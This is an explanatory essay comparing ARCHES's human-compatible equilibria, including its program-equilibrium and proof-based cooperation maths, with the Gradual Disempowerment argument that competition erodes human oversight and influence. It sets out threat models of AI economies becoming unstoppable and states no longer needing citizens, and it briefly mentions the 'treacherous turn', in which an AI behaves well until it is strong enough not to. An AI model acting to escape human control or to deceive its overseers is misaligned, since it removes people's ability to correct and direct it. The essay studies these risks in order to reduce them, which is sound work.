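# Human-compatible equilibria in ARCHES and competitive selection against human oversight in gradual disempowerment

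## The two documents and the question between them

Human-compatible equilibria and gradual disempowerment are two ideas from research on AI risk. Both concern what happens to people once AI systems can do most work better or more cheaply than humans. A human-compatible equilibrium is a stable interaction between people and AI systems whose dynamics do not destroy or replace the people. Gradual disempowerment is the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and states as AI replaces people in many small steps, without any coordinated seizure of power. The question between the two is whether anything will keep people able to shape what happens. Those looking for human-compatible equilibria hope that people can keep some roles despite competition, while those worried about gradual disempowerment expect competition to push people out of those roles or leave them with nothing to decide.

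The question depends on the assumption that AI will keep improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, identifies uninterrupted technological progress as an assumption these scenarios share, even when it is unstated. Readers who expect progress to stall will find the question less pressing.

Critch and Krueger introduced the idea of human-compatible equilibria in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, dated June 11, 2020. Andrew Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley, and David Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already had some interest in human extinction and wanted to know what technical work might make it less likely. The report lists 29 research directions, each with a scenario in which it could help, a note on how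 it could do harm, and usually some existing work to build on. Critch and Krueger did not argue that extinction is likely, and they did not rank the directions. Direction 29, the last, is a search for economic and social roles in which there would be little or no incentive to replace a person with an AI system.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues published the second document, *Gradual Disempowerment*, on January 28, 2025. It describes a risk from incremental improvements in AI, whereas earlier writers had mostly feared an abrupt takeover. It argues, in six claims, that economies and states serve people partly because they need people's work, and that this reason weakens as AI takes over the work. Its six authors, who include Krueger, presented a version at the International Conference on Machine Learning later that year as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*.

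Krueger co-wrote both documents, so it would be odd to read them as the work of rival schools. ARCHES already contains a scenario in which autonomous corporations sustain an economy without people, who lose the leverage that trade had given them. The documents differ more in what they count as the catastrophe. Critch and Krueger chose human extinction because it is fairly concrete and most people agree that it would be bad, and they explicitly left out futures in which people survive but do not flourish. Kulveit and colleagues count the loss of human influence itself as the harm, with extinction as its extreme case.

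Critch described a case that falls between the two lines in a 2020 podcast interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*. He imagined an unstoppable technology that builds infrastructure around the world to look after everyone's health and education. Critch and Krueger call such technology "prepotent", meaning that it changes the Earth at least as much as humanity has, and that no group of people could halt or reverse the change, even if all of them agreed to. By their definition, the technology he imagined is not misaligned, since people survive, but they may have stopped shaping events. Critch allowed that, after enough reflection on the value of autonomy, people might judge any unstoppable system to be wrong.

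### Delegation

Critch and Krueger describe the relation between people and AI systems as delegation, in which people who want something done hand responsibility for it to one or more systems. They sort cases by the number of people and the number of systems, giving the number of people first.

Suppose a woman who lives in an apartment building asks an AI assistant to book a plumber. This is single/single delegation, with one person and one system. If she also has a system that pays her bills, this becomes single/multi delegation, which allows a new kind of fault in which the payment system could block the plumber's deposit as suspected fraud. Multi/single delegation arises when all the residents share one system that runs the boiler and they cannot agree on a temperature. In multi/multi delegation, every resident has an assistant, the plumber has a scheduling system, and the assistants compete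 for the same Saturday morning. A company or a ministry can also count as a single stakeholder if its members are organised well enough to act as one.

Critch began using these terms in 2018, in a course at Berkeley, because students kept switching between the four situations without noticing. In the Future of Life Institute interview, he illustrated the fourth with customer service. Microsoft might receive thousands of emails a day and pay OpenAI for a system that summarises what the customers want. The customers are responsible for what they ask, OpenAI for the summary, and Microsoft for what it does next, but nobody is responsible for the whole. Critch expected companies to solve the parts of this problem that cost them money. He thought the rest would remain the main source of risk to humanity, because no company's incentives cover it.

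A single/single arrangement also tends not to last. Once one party can delegate effectively to a powerful system, others want a share in its control, its makers want to sell copies, and competitors want to build their own. Critch and Krueger call this the multiplicity thesis. It is debatable whether it calls for technical work in advance. They cite the Montreal Protocol as a reason for optimism, since it banned the chemicals that damage the ozone layer only 14 years after scientists discovered the damage. They also cite a reason for concern, the "flash crash" of May 6, 2010, when competing firms' trading algorithms interacted to produce one of the most dramatic events in the history of financial markets. They leave the question open, concluding only that it is wise to think through multi/multi delegation in technical detail before society needs the answers.

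Critch's own view was more urgent. A company cannot sell a powerful system that does not do what its buyer wants, so solving the single/single problem, with one person and one system, also allows the system into the economy. By then, he argued, it is too late for researchers to study the interactions among many such systems. He accepted the case for starting with the single/single problem, since a builder needs to understand the material before building a house.

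### Equilibrium and competitive selection

Competition requires at least two parties, so both documents are mainly about the multi/multi case. Each relies on an idea about the outcome that competition settles into.

A Nash equilibrium is a situation in which no participant could do better by changing only their own behaviour. If one of two bakeries on a street starts opening on Sundays, the other loses customers, so it opens too. Neither would then gain by closing alone, so the situation is stable. Both bakers might prefer to close on Sundays and have the day off, but neither can bring that about without the other. An equilibrium can therefore last even if everyone in it would prefer a different outcome.

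In this example the bakers change what they do but remain bakers. Critch and Krueger ask about a deeper kind of stability, in which nobody has a reason to replace the baker with something else.

Competitive selection is the process by which firms, states or ideas that do better under competition grow or are imitated while the others shrink. It can work without anyone changing their mind. Suppose one group of firms uses AI for purchasing and grows by 10 per cent a year, while another group, initially of equal total size, keeps human buyers and grows by 5 per cent. The first group will account for about 72 per cent of the combined total after 20 years and about 91 per cent after 50. Human buyers will have become marginal even though every firm in the second group has grown and none has dismissed a buyer. Imitation makes the process faster because managers who see a competitor prosper can copy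 its methods.

Whether competition selects for or against keeping people involved depends on what brings success. If customers paid extra for bread sourced by a human buyer, competition would favour the firms with human buyers. An arrangement that keeps people in place can survive competition if those who abandon it do worse, but if they do better, one defector may be enough to start its decline.

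### Role, oversight and influence

Human roles, human oversight and human influence are different things that people can keep, but arguments about AI often switch between them. A human role is a task or position that a person still holds. Human oversight is a person's ability to review, correct or stop what an AI system does. Human influence is how much outcomes depend on what people want, whether or not they hold roles or oversee anything.

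Suppose the law requires an official to sign every decision approving an application for disability benefits. An AI system reads the medical files and drafts 400 decisions a day, with reasons that she has neither the time nor the training to check. She signs them all. An organisation chart would still show a human in charge of every case, but she has almost no oversight left. Critch and Krueger say successful delegation requires three abilities, which are comprehension of what a system will do, instruction, and control, meaning the ability to take a situation back when the other two fail. The official still has a little control because she can refuse to sign, but without comprehension she cannot tell when to refuse. The outcomes do not depend on her judgment, though they may still depend on what other people want if legislators wrote the rules that the system applies and can change them.

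People can also keep oversight of AI systems while losing influence. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its own *Gradual disempowerment*, imagines a corporate board that tries to change course against the advice of its AI systems and sees the share price plummet because the systems had the better strategy. The board had the power to overrule the systems, but it is unlikely to use that power often. The example is hypothetical, as is a companion case in which officials find they do not understand the systems behind key public services well enough to change them.

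People can have influence without a job or a right of inspection. A pensioner who oversees nothing still affects what shops stock by buying things and what governments do by voting. Critch and Krueger's definition of prepotence allows for similar influence on the largest scale, since people who could no longer stop a technology's effects might still have some ability to channel them.

Later work draws related distinctions. Bales, in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, uses philosophical work on the nature of power to separate several senses in which an AI takeover could disempower humanity. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes a future in which people remain numerous and prosperous and formal authority persists, but people no longer have effective influence. This counts as permanent disempowerment only if they have also lost every realistic means of regaining that influence.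 On that view, the benefits official's situation is serious but reversible as long as someone could still hire more staff or switch the system off.

People can hand over a decision without losing influence. A patient who follows a pharmacist's advice, for example, will usually get what she wanted. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in practice, likewise distinguishes disempowerment from deference. It also describes an intermediate stage, in which people will probably compete with teams of humans and AI assistants before they compete with autonomous AI systems. If such teams win on efficiency while their output drifts away from what their human members value, the work will serve people less even though they keep their roles, and this change would not be visible in a count of jobs.

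### What makes a research problem tractable

Both documents call for research, but the two kinds look very different. For this comparison, a problem is tractable if it does well on four tests.

The question between the two documents should be well posed, meaning that people can agree beforehand on what would count as an answer. Whether two given programs are in equilibrium in a given game is well posed once someone has written down the game. The question of whether people are losing influence becomes well posed only when someone specifies which people, which decisions and what measure. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses a scale for human agency from 0 (none) to 1 (strong effective influence), but leaves open how that influence is distributed among people and which decisions they can still contest, so two researchers could assign different numbers to the same country without either having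 made a mistake.

One test of the problem is whether a small team could advance it within a year or two. ARCHES covers part of this test under the heading "Actionability", where Critch and Krueger list existing work from which a researcher could start. The computer scientist David Duvenaud, a co-author of the 2025 paper, called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on the "treacherous turn", in which an AI system behaves well until it is strong enough to stop doing so.

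An answer should be falsifiable by proof or data. A theorem meets this test, and so does a forecast that wages will fall below a stated share of national income by a stated year. A prediction that people will eventually lose influence does not, because it sets no deadline and so no observation could contradict it.

Finally, a result should be able to change what firms or governments do. Critch and Krueger gave each research direction a "scenario-driven motivation", a causal path from the research to a lower risk of extinction. Governments may still be unwilling to take that path. For gradual disempowerment, 80,000 Hours finds it unclear which interventions would be best and recommends more work on understanding the problem.

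The tests can conflict. Reducing the economy to two programs and a table of payoffs makes the problem easier to state and check, but the result may be of no use to any ministry. A researcher who starts instead from a ministry's worries, such as whether its officials still understand the decisions they sign, may spend the first year deciding what to measure.

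## ARCHES: finding roles in which people would not be replaced

One answer Critch and Krueger proposed to the economic displacement of humans, which they call Type 2b risk, was to look for roles that people could keep. In these scenarios, most people have no power to bid for the survival of the human species because AI systems have replaced them in the economy. Unemployment alone does not produce this result. An economy in which machines did most of the trading and consuming would strike many people as bleak, but it would threaten human survival only if it could also run without people.

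### An economy that needs no people

The route to such an economy begins with autonomous corporations, firms run by AI systems. Idealistic founders might set them up in finance, supply-chain management or manufacturing to make those industries more transparent or efficient. Others might later move into mining, oil drilling and forestry and sell raw materials to the manufacturers. Eventually some of these firms might together be able to sustain and expand an economy on their own. As long as a mine needs human miners or customers, people can influence it by refusing to work or buy. If the mine sells ore to an automated smelter and buys automated repairs, a strike or boycott has no effect. People have then lost what Critch and Krueger call their trade leverage. Critch later developed the idea into a scenario he named the production web.

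An economy of this kind could become prepotent, and so unstoppable, even if no single system in it were especially powerful. Critch and Krueger count any collection of automated decision-making units as an AI system, whether the units cooperate or compete, so a whole economy can qualify. They also avoid assuming that the machines are more intelligent than people in every field. A virus, for example, has no intelligence but can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond.

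Critch and Krueger use what they call the human fragility argument to explain why losing control could lead to extinction. Human bodies need oxygen, liquid water, digestible food and a narrow range of temperatures, pressures and radiation levels, while machines already operate under the ocean, in space and on Mars. An economy run by machines for machines could therefore use up resources or release waste in ways that made the Earth uninhabitable for people without harming its own production. Any particular path to that outcome is unlikely, but there are many paths. For example, if human survival depended on ten conditions, and each had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing over a century, the chance that at least one would fail would be about 40 per cent.

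The argument is weaker if the machine economy is not a random draw from all possible economies. ARCHES compares an arbitrary prepotent system to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be deadly to humans. But people would found the first autonomous corporations under existing environmental laws. Critch and Krueger accept that careful, coordinated work on safety would lower the risk, but do not estimate how much would be enough. They also allow that the leading autonomous corporations might coordinate to give people something like social assistance and environmental protection. The corporations would need some reason other than the value of human work. Critch and Krueger's main worry is that nobody would have decided to deploy the machine economy as a whole, so nobody would be responsible for making it safe.

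Displacement can also lead to what Critch and Krueger call Type 2c risk, or human enfeeblement, in which people become physically or mentally weaker because AI systems assist or interfere with them. If machines did most of the work, people might lose the abilities that the work had exercised, and would be more likely to mismanage dangerous technologies inherited from earlier generations. Critch and Krueger recommend tracking physical health, attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory and interpersonal skills to detect any widespread decline. They found that most research on how the internet and other media affect health was observational, which made it hard to base policy advice on it.

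Keeping people in economic roles could reduce both displacement and enfeeblement, but not every role would reduce both. In a separate research direction, on hierarchies of AI systems with people at each level, Critch and Krueger write that more human roles would reduce displacement, and that roles which maintain valuable skills would also reduce enfeeblement. For example, a job that consists of pressing a button once a day would provide an income and perhaps some leverage, but it would not maintain skills such as numeracy.

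If nobody could gain by replacing the people in a role, no one would need to enforce a rule against replacing them. This is why equilibria are attractive, and in Direction 29 Critch and Krueger try to make the search for them precise. A government could instead try to preserve human roles by forbidding firms to replace people, but it would have to enforce the ban against every firm that stood to profit from breaking it, and against competitors abroad.

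### The blog and the three obstacles

Critch and Krueger introduce Direction 29 with an example of a person losing a role. Alice runs a small business and starts a blog to attract clients. She learns that other owners in her industry pay specialist firms to write blogs that rank highly in search engines, so she hires such a firm to design the layout. When she still falls too far behind her competitors in Google's rankings, she lets the firm choose her headlines as well. Eventually the firm writes whole posts, imitating the style and content of more successful companies.

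Nobody forces Alice to stop writing, and each of her decisions makes sense given what her competitors are doing. But her role as a writer is not in equilibrium with the search engine, because at every stage she can do better by handing over a little more of the writing. The example is mild, since Alice still owns the business and the firm that replaces her may well employ human writers. It shows how someone can lose a role in small steps, but not that they would be unable to find another.

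Critch and Krueger give three reasons why a game might have no equilibrium that includes a person. She may be too slow compared with the software that would replace her. She may make worse decisions. Or other parties may be unable to verify what she will do, since a person, unlike a computer, cannot produce a record of her internal processes. Unlike the other two reasons, the third does not depend on how well she does the work. An honest and competent person could be replaced by a machine no more honest than she is, simply because its honesty is easier to check.

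A person cannot be replaced in a game where the other party asks "Are you human?" and rewards only players who pass the check. Critch and Krueger call this example trivial, since its rules stipulate that being human earns the reward. They use it to pose the central question of this research direction, which is whether there are any other games in which humans are, in practice, irreplaceable.

### Programs that read each other

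Critch and Krueger make the question precise with a concept from Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004). Each player submits a computer program, which plays a game on the player's behalf and can read the other programs' code before it acts. The programs are in a program equilibrium if no player could get a higher expected payoff by submitting a different program while the others' programs stayed the same. In symbols, if p_i is player i's program and U_i is player i's expected payoff, then U_i(p_1, …, p_i′, …, p_n) ≤ U_i(p_1, …, p_i, …, p_n) for every player i and every alternative program p_i′.

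A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players choose programs. In the original game, a player who considers changing her action assumes that the other player's action will stay the same. In the program game, she assumes only that the other player's program will stay the same, and that program may act differently after reading her new one. ARCHES stresses another difference, which matters for jobs. A player outside a Nash equilibrium has a reason to change her strategy, whereas a player outside a program equilibrium has a reason to replace the whole agent that acts for her. For example, Alice changes her strategy when she writes shorter posts, and she replaces the agent when she hands the blog to the firm.

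The Prisoner's Dilemma shows how much difference it makes when programs can read each other. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with player A's payoff first:

| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, each player gains 1 by defecting and lowers the other player's payoff by 2. In an ordinary single round, the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect, which leaves each with 1 instead of the 2 they would get if both cooperated.

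Tennenholtz considered a program that compares its own text with the text of the other player's program. It cooperates if the two are identical and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, both cooperate and each receives 2. If one player submits anything else, the other player's program defects, and the player who switched receives at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so they cooperate even though they play only once and have no reputation to protect. *Similarity-based cooperative equilibrium* (2022) traces the same program to earlier papers from the 1980s.

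Tennenholtz also proved a much more general result. For each player, the others can hold her payoff down to some minimum, however well she responds. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, this minimum is 1, since she can always defect. A program equilibrium can produce any combination of payoffs that the players could reach by choosing their actions, with or without randomness, as long as every player gets at least her minimum. The programs sustain these payoffs by punishing anyone who submits a different program.

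This result only partly helps people, because many of the equilibria would give them a stable but poor place. Suppose a person always cooperates and a machine cooperates only 60 per cent of the time. The person's average payoff is 1.2 and the machine's is 2.4. Both are above the minimum of 1, so suitable programs could make the arrangement stable. Two programs that always defect are also in equilibrium. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) notes that players can turn an equilibrium of the original game into a program equilibrium by submitting programs that always take that equilibrium's actions.

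### Cooperation by proof

Comparing texts is of little use to a person, who has no source code to match a machine's. It is also unreliable between machines. Critch points out that two copies of the program would defect against each other if one had an extra comment, or if one were written in C++ and the other in Python. He wanted programs that could cooperate with partners unlike themselves.

The program he studied, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof, up to some maximum length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Against a program that always cooperates, FairBot easily finds a short proof and cooperates. Two FairBots also cooperate with each other if the maximum length is large enough. This is surprising because each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, so one would expect both to search up to the limit and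 then defect. Critch had asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what two FairBots would do, and all of them answered incorrectly at first, as he had himself.

The two programs cooperate if the limit is high enough. If the statement that both cooperate (call it S) has a short enough proof, each FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes S true. This follows from the programs' code, so it is possible to prove "if S is provable, then S is true". By Löb's theorem, a result in logic, any formal system that can prove a statement of that form can also prove S itself. A proof of S therefore exists, and the two programs find it and cooperate. The ordinary theorem places no limit on the length of proofs, but a real program has to stop searching at some point, so Critch proved a version that works with limited proof lengths.

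*A Parametric, Resource-Bounded Generalization of Löb's Theorem, and a Robust Cooperation Criterion* (Critch, 2019) contains both this result and a theorem about cooperation between different programs. Two programs will cooperate, even if they share no code, as long as each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will and both can search through sufficiently long proofs. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014) had already shown that idealised agents can cooperate in a similar way and be unexploitable, meaning that they never cooperate with an opponent that defects. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, by Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, later studied programs that run their opponents' code instead of proving things about it.

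These results are about very simple games. Critch defends starting there by comparing the work to that of Thomas Schelling, who analysed simple games before applying the same ideas to nuclear deterrence. Elsewhere Critch writes that such results matter mainly because they show how counterintuitive these interactions can be, and that the subject needs much more research. Their most serious limitation for finding human roles is that each player must be able to read the other's code, which Critch calls an extreme scenario for two humans but trivial for computer systems.

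### What it costs to be hard to verify

An example shows why this difference matters in a market. Suppose a deal pays a firm 10 if its partner is honest and costs it 10 if the partner cheats. Because the firm can inspect a machine partner's code, it is 99 per cent sure that the machine is honest, and the deal is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8. The firm is only 90 per cent sure that a human partner is honest, so the same deal with her is worth 0.90 × 10 − 0.10 × 10, or 8. If the two partners are otherwise equal, she can keep the role only by giving up at least 1.8 per deal. If she earns 3 per deal, that leaves her with at most 1.2. If she earns 1.5, she would have to pay the firm at least 0.3 per deal to keep working.

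These figures depend on how much the firm trusts her, which may be less than her honesty warrants. Someone who never cheats loses the same 1.8 if she cannot prove that she doesn't.

The gap grows when a transaction involves many partners. Suppose there are ten, their honesty is independent, and a single cheat ruins the deal. With ten machines, the chance that everyone is honest is about 90 per cent, and the deal's expected value is about 8.1. With ten people, the chance is about 35 per cent, and the firm should expect to lose about 3. Replacing one of the ten machines with a person lowers the expected value by about 1.6. In an economy made up of long chains of automated deals, leaving people out might be more sensible than negotiating a discount with each of them.

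People could also narrow the gap by agreeing to penalties for cheating. Critch and Krueger observe, in their discussion of hierarchies, that human laws can hold individuals accountable because individuals can be punished. If the woman in the example agreed to pay the firm 18 whenever she cheated, the deal with her would also be worth 9.8. But the machine's owner could offer a similar guarantee and might have more money to back it.

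It is also uncertain whether a firm could be 99 per cent sure of the machine. Critch and Krueger note that an AI system can keep a perfect log of its internal states, but how much of that log anyone will understand depends on progress in transparency research. If the firm were only 85 per cent sure of the machine, the deal with it would be worth 7 and the person would have an advantage of 1. Making AI systems easier to check, which safety researchers have good reasons to want, therefore reduces the person's advantage.

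### Putting a person into the equation

Since a person has no source code to submit, Critch and Krueger suggest using a model of her instead. They informally define a human-compatible equilibrium for a given game as a triple (H, P, Q). H is the human being, Q is the AI system, and P is a program that represents how H makes decisions. The triple has to meet two conditions:

- P and Q are in a program equilibrium.
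- The way P plays against Q is an excellent predictor of the way H plays against Q.

The equilibrium condition means that nobody could gain within the game by replacing P with another program, even one nothing like a human. The prediction condition is meant to extend this stability from the model, P, to the person, H. Critch and Krueger say that how much assurance this gives depends on how far people, and Q itself, can rely on P as a model of H.

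ARCHES anticipates the worry that any program P able to reach an equilibrium with Q might have to be too different from a human being to represent one. It replies that highly transparent systems with different goals can cooperate by simulating each other or proving things about each other, as Critch's theorem shows. This answers part of the worry, since P would not need to share Q's goals or code. It leaves open whether a program can model a person faithfully and still be simple enough for Q to prove things about.

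As the next step, ARCHES proposes building a "stack overflow resistant human-compatible program equilibrium". A stack overflow is a crash that can happen when a program keeps starting new tasks before it has finished the old ones. If P predicts Q by simulating it, and Q does the same with P, each simulation contains another and neither program ever decides. Critch's proof method avoids this regress, and researchers would build the same logical structure into probabilistic programs, which make some choices at random and are often used to model human thinking. Early experiments could use existing models from cognitive science as stand-ins for people. Later, AI systems in the real world might use such models to judge how cooperative the people around them are, so that a machine economy would not exclude people merely because they cannot prove mathematically that they are trustworthy.

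This is a well-posed project that a small team could start. Given a game, a model and an AI system, researchers can check whether the model and the system are in equilibrium and then test the model's predictions on real people. But two difficulties would remain even if the experiments succeeded.

One problem is that H, unlike P, is not bound by P's code. Suppose P and Q cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma above, so that each receives 2. If H knows that Q relies on P, she can defect and receive 3, leaving Q's owner with nothing. If she does this in one game out of ten, the owner's average falls from 2 to 1.8, and the owner has a reason to look for a partner whose code determines what it does. P would therefore have to predict how people behave once they know that a machine is relying on a model of them.

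The other difficulty is that an excellent model of a person is also a candidate to replace her. If P makes the same decisions as H, an employer who switches from H to P gains nothing within the game but may save her salary outside it. Critch and Krueger also ask what instructions might help a person reach an equilibrium with an AI system, but a person who follows a fixed procedure is easier to automate as well as easier to predict. To rule out replacement, the payoffs would have to include wages, running costs and anything of value that only a human being can supply. The formal definition does not specify what that might be, so it provides a way to test a proposed human role but not a way to find one.

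The definition also covers only one person and one AI system, while the displacement that Critch and Krueger fear involves whole populations of firms. They mention population equilibria in describing Direction 29 but do not define them. A role that is stable between two parties could still disappear if the firms that offer it grow more slowly than others.

### Survival, control and the side effect

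Critch and Krueger placed Direction 29 under the heading of multi/multi control, but their definition requires only that the interaction does not destroy or replace people. It does not require that people remain in control of AI systems. If Google rewarded blogs by human authors, Alice might keep writing hers indefinitely, but she would have no say in how the search engine ranked them, even though her role depended on those rankings.

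ARCHES does discuss control elsewhere. Critch and Krueger suggest that if researchers could work out the most that AI systems can do with a given amount of computing power, people could limit that power enough to stay in control while still benefiting from the systems. They also suggest that AI systems might defer to human decisions, and that this deference might remain stable as the systems evolved and copied themselves. They describe these equilibria as potentially an important class of human-compatible equilibria, which implies that there could be others in which AI systems do not defer to anyone.

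Critch and Krueger warn that progress on human-compatible equilibria might improve people's understanding of equilibria in general, which someone could use, deliberately or by accident, to develop populations of AI systems that interact very stably with one another but poorly with humans. They give similar warnings about research on programs that read each other's code, on coordination among AI systems, and on machines that learn ethical principles by cooperating. In each case, the methods might work between machines before anyone had found a way to include people.

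Proof-based cooperation is a clear example, because machines can use it immediately but people can use it only through a model that does not yet exist. If it raised a firm's trust in machine partners from 99 to 99.9 per cent but left its trust in people at 90 per cent, the discount a person had to offer in the earlier example would rise from 1.8 to 1.98. Critch and Krueger thought that methods that allowed a human to be one of the coordinating agents could be considerably safer in the long run, but when they surveyed the existing methods in 2020, they found none that seemed particularly suitable.

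## Gradual disempowerment: why competition would remove human influence

Losing work to machines would matter more if economies and governments stopped serving people they no longer needed. Kulveit and colleagues think this would probably happen, and expect competition to give almost everyone in charge of an institution a reason to stop relying on people.

### The six claims

Kulveit and colleagues call large arrangements such as economies, states and cultures "societal systems", and call a system aligned if it tends to produce what people want. Their argument has six steps, some describing the world as it is and some describing what would follow if it changed.

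| Step | Claim | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Societal systems are fairly well aligned with people at present, but nothing guarantees this. | Empirical |
| 2 | People keep the systems aligned explicitly, through acts such as voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems need human work and thought. | Empirical |
| 3 | If the systems come to rely less on human work and thought, both kinds of alignment will weaken and outcomes may drift away from what people want. | Conditional |
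| 4 | Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do. | Conditional, with an empirical premise |
| 5 | The systems influence one another, so misalignment in one can worsen it in the others. | Empirical about the influence, conditional about the harm |
| 6 | If misalignment keeps growing across the systems, people will probably lose the ability to command resources or influence outcomes, which would be an existential catastrophe. | Conditional, with a value judgment |

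The argument also needs the premise that AI will replace people, which is not among these six claims. A reader could accept all six and still expect no disempowerment, for example if they think machines will remain too unreliable or governments will step in. Kulveit and colleagues defend this premise separately, by describing why managers, officials and private individuals would each want to hand more over to AI. Most of the dispute is about this part of the argument.

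### Explicit and implicit alignment

Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts, such as voting for a mayor because he promises better buses. Implicit alignment comes from institutions needing people's work and cooperation. A city has to attract bus drivers, nurses and teachers, so it has a reason to keep its streets safe and its schools open even in years without an election. Kulveit and colleagues think people underestimate implicit alignment because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

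Two figures for the United States roughly show how much the economy depends on people. Consumer spending makes up nearly 70 per cent of gross domestic product (GDP), so businesses mostly produce what households will buy. Labour receives about 60 per cent of GDP, so most income goes to people in return for work. The first figure divides GDP by buyer and the second by recipient of income, but they are connected because most households pay for what they buy out of their wages. A clerk who loses her job to an AI system is no longer needed by her employer and, once her savings run out, loses much of her influence as a customer. Losing implicit alignment can therefore weaken explicit alignment too.

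*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a response to the paper, finds the economic part of the argument unconvincing. People would stop earning wages, but some would still own capital, and AI systems could invest it for them. If AI systems earned no wages, all income would be capital income and would go to people. Consumer spending could then stay near 70 per cent of GDP even if labour's share fell to zero.

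This is a better defence of humanity's share of total income than of most people's share. Suppose the richest tenth of households own 90 per cent of the capital and earn 30 per cent of the wages. With labour's share at 60 per cent, they receive 54 of every 100 dollars of income. If wages disappeared and all income went to capital, they would receive 90, and everyone else's share would fall from 46 to 10. Businesses would still make things for human customers, but for far fewer of them.

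### Firms that keep human oversight

In a market, customers and investors decide which firms grow. If firms with little human oversight sell cheaper products and grow faster, shoppers looking for low prices and pension funds looking for growth will favour them, even if neither wants fewer people in charge. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI eventually to make better and faster decisions than people about investment, supply chains and the use of resources, and they expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind companies willing to give it up.

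How much a firm loses by keeping oversight depends on how often reviewers find mistakes and who pays for those mistakes. Suppose a freight company's AI system arranges 200 shipments a day, and a person needs six minutes to check each one. Checking them all takes 20 hours a day, which costs $800 at $40 an hour. If the system gets one shipment in 200 wrong, each mistake costs the company $2,000, and the reviewers catch every one, the checks save $2,000 a day, well above their cost. If the system improves until it gets only one shipment in 1,000 wrong, the checks save an average of $400 a day, half of what they cost, and a competitor that drops them can charge less.

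The company could also have a reason to drop the checks even if the system did not improve. If $1,600 of each $2,000 loss fell on truck drivers or the public, the checks would again save the company only $400 a day, although they would still prevent $2,000 of harm. Competition is therefore most likely to remove oversight that protects people outside the company. Laws that make the company pay for the whole loss would restore its reason to keep the checks, at least until the system became more accurate.

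Other pressures would also favor replacing people with AI. A firm that needs another expert in customs law has to find someone with years of training, but it can run another copy of an AI system for the cost of the computing. Employers also have to comply with minimum wages, safety standards and payroll taxes, and few comparable rules apply to AI. A worker who earns $100 a day might cost her employer $120 with taxes, so a system that did the same work for $115 would replace her even though it cost more than her wage. Kulveit and colleagues expect regulators to be slow to close such gaps.

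"Gradual Disempowerment" also predicts that people will invest less in human skills once they think AI will make those skills obsolete. This can make a mistaken forecast come true. If hospitals stop training radiologists because they expect AI to read scans within ten years, and the technology is late, they will have too few radiologists and may have to rely on a system they would otherwise have rejected.

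AI could also make existing bad incentives more harmful. A company that earns money from ads already has a reason to keep teenagers on its app past midnight. Some of its designers may object, and each can test only a few ideas. An AI system could try thousands of variations and keep whichever held attention longest. The company would then pursue the same goal more effectively, at the expense of the teenagers' sleep.

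### States that no longer need their citizens

Governments compete with other countries rather than for customers. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a country which relies on people for defence, economic development or regulation could fall behind countries that give more power to AI. Possible first-mover advantages in war, economic planning and diplomacy would encourage governments to adopt AI early. AI systems would appeal to governments for domestic reasons too, because they can work around the clock and apply a policy consistently. If a government can control them, they also do not take bribes, build up their own power bases or refuse orders on grounds of conscience.

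Citizens have benefited from officials' ability to refuse orders. Police and soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, and a government that mistreats the groups it recruits them from risks a coup, or soldiers who stand aside while others overthrow it. Automated forces would remove these risks for the government. Better surveillance might also let it stop protests before they grew large enough to matter, which would take away revolt as the population's last resort.

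Taxes are another reason for governments to look after their citizens. Suppose a government collects 100 in taxes, 80 of which depends on its citizens' work, and spends 5 on universities. If closing the universities would eventually reduce the 80 by a tenth, closing them would save 5 and lose 8. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and only 10 depended on citizens' work, closing the universities would save 5 and lose 1. The government might still keep them open because voters wanted it to, but it would no longer have a financial reason to.

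Kulveit and colleagues compare such a government to a rentier state, which lives mainly on income from a resource such as oil. Citizens who pay little tax tend to take less part in politics, and rulers can use the resource income to buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. The comparison is only suggestive, because oil money does not determine how a country is governed. Norway was already a democracy when it began producing oil in the 1970s and has remained one. But the Norwegian state still needs Norwegians to run its ministries, teach in its schools and serve in its police, and no existing rentier state has been able to do without people as completely as an automated one could.

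The law could also become harder for people to use. People now write, interpret and enforce it, using discretion at every stage. If AI systems drafted most legislation and decided most cases, the rules might grow too complex for anyone to follow without an AI system's help. A citizen could still have the right to appeal but be unable to tell whether she had grounds.

Research on international relations gives some support to the idea that competition shapes governments. *Anarchy as Architect* (MacInnes and colleagues, International Studies Quarterly, 2024) connects the internal structure of states to technology and to competitive pressure from other states. If this is right, a technology that made a less humane form of government more competitive could help that form spread, even if few people preferred it.

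Competition has selected among forms of government before. Spruyt (1994), in *Institutional selection in international relations*, describes how territorial states displaced Europe's city-states and leagues of trading cities by about the middle of the 17th century. Territorial states standardised weights and measures, and they had more rational economies along with a greater capacity to wage war. But this took centuries, and selection among states may be weaker now. Costa Rica, for example, has survived since abolishing its army in 1948. A country that refused to automate its government might therefore become poorer or less influential than its neighbours without disappearing.

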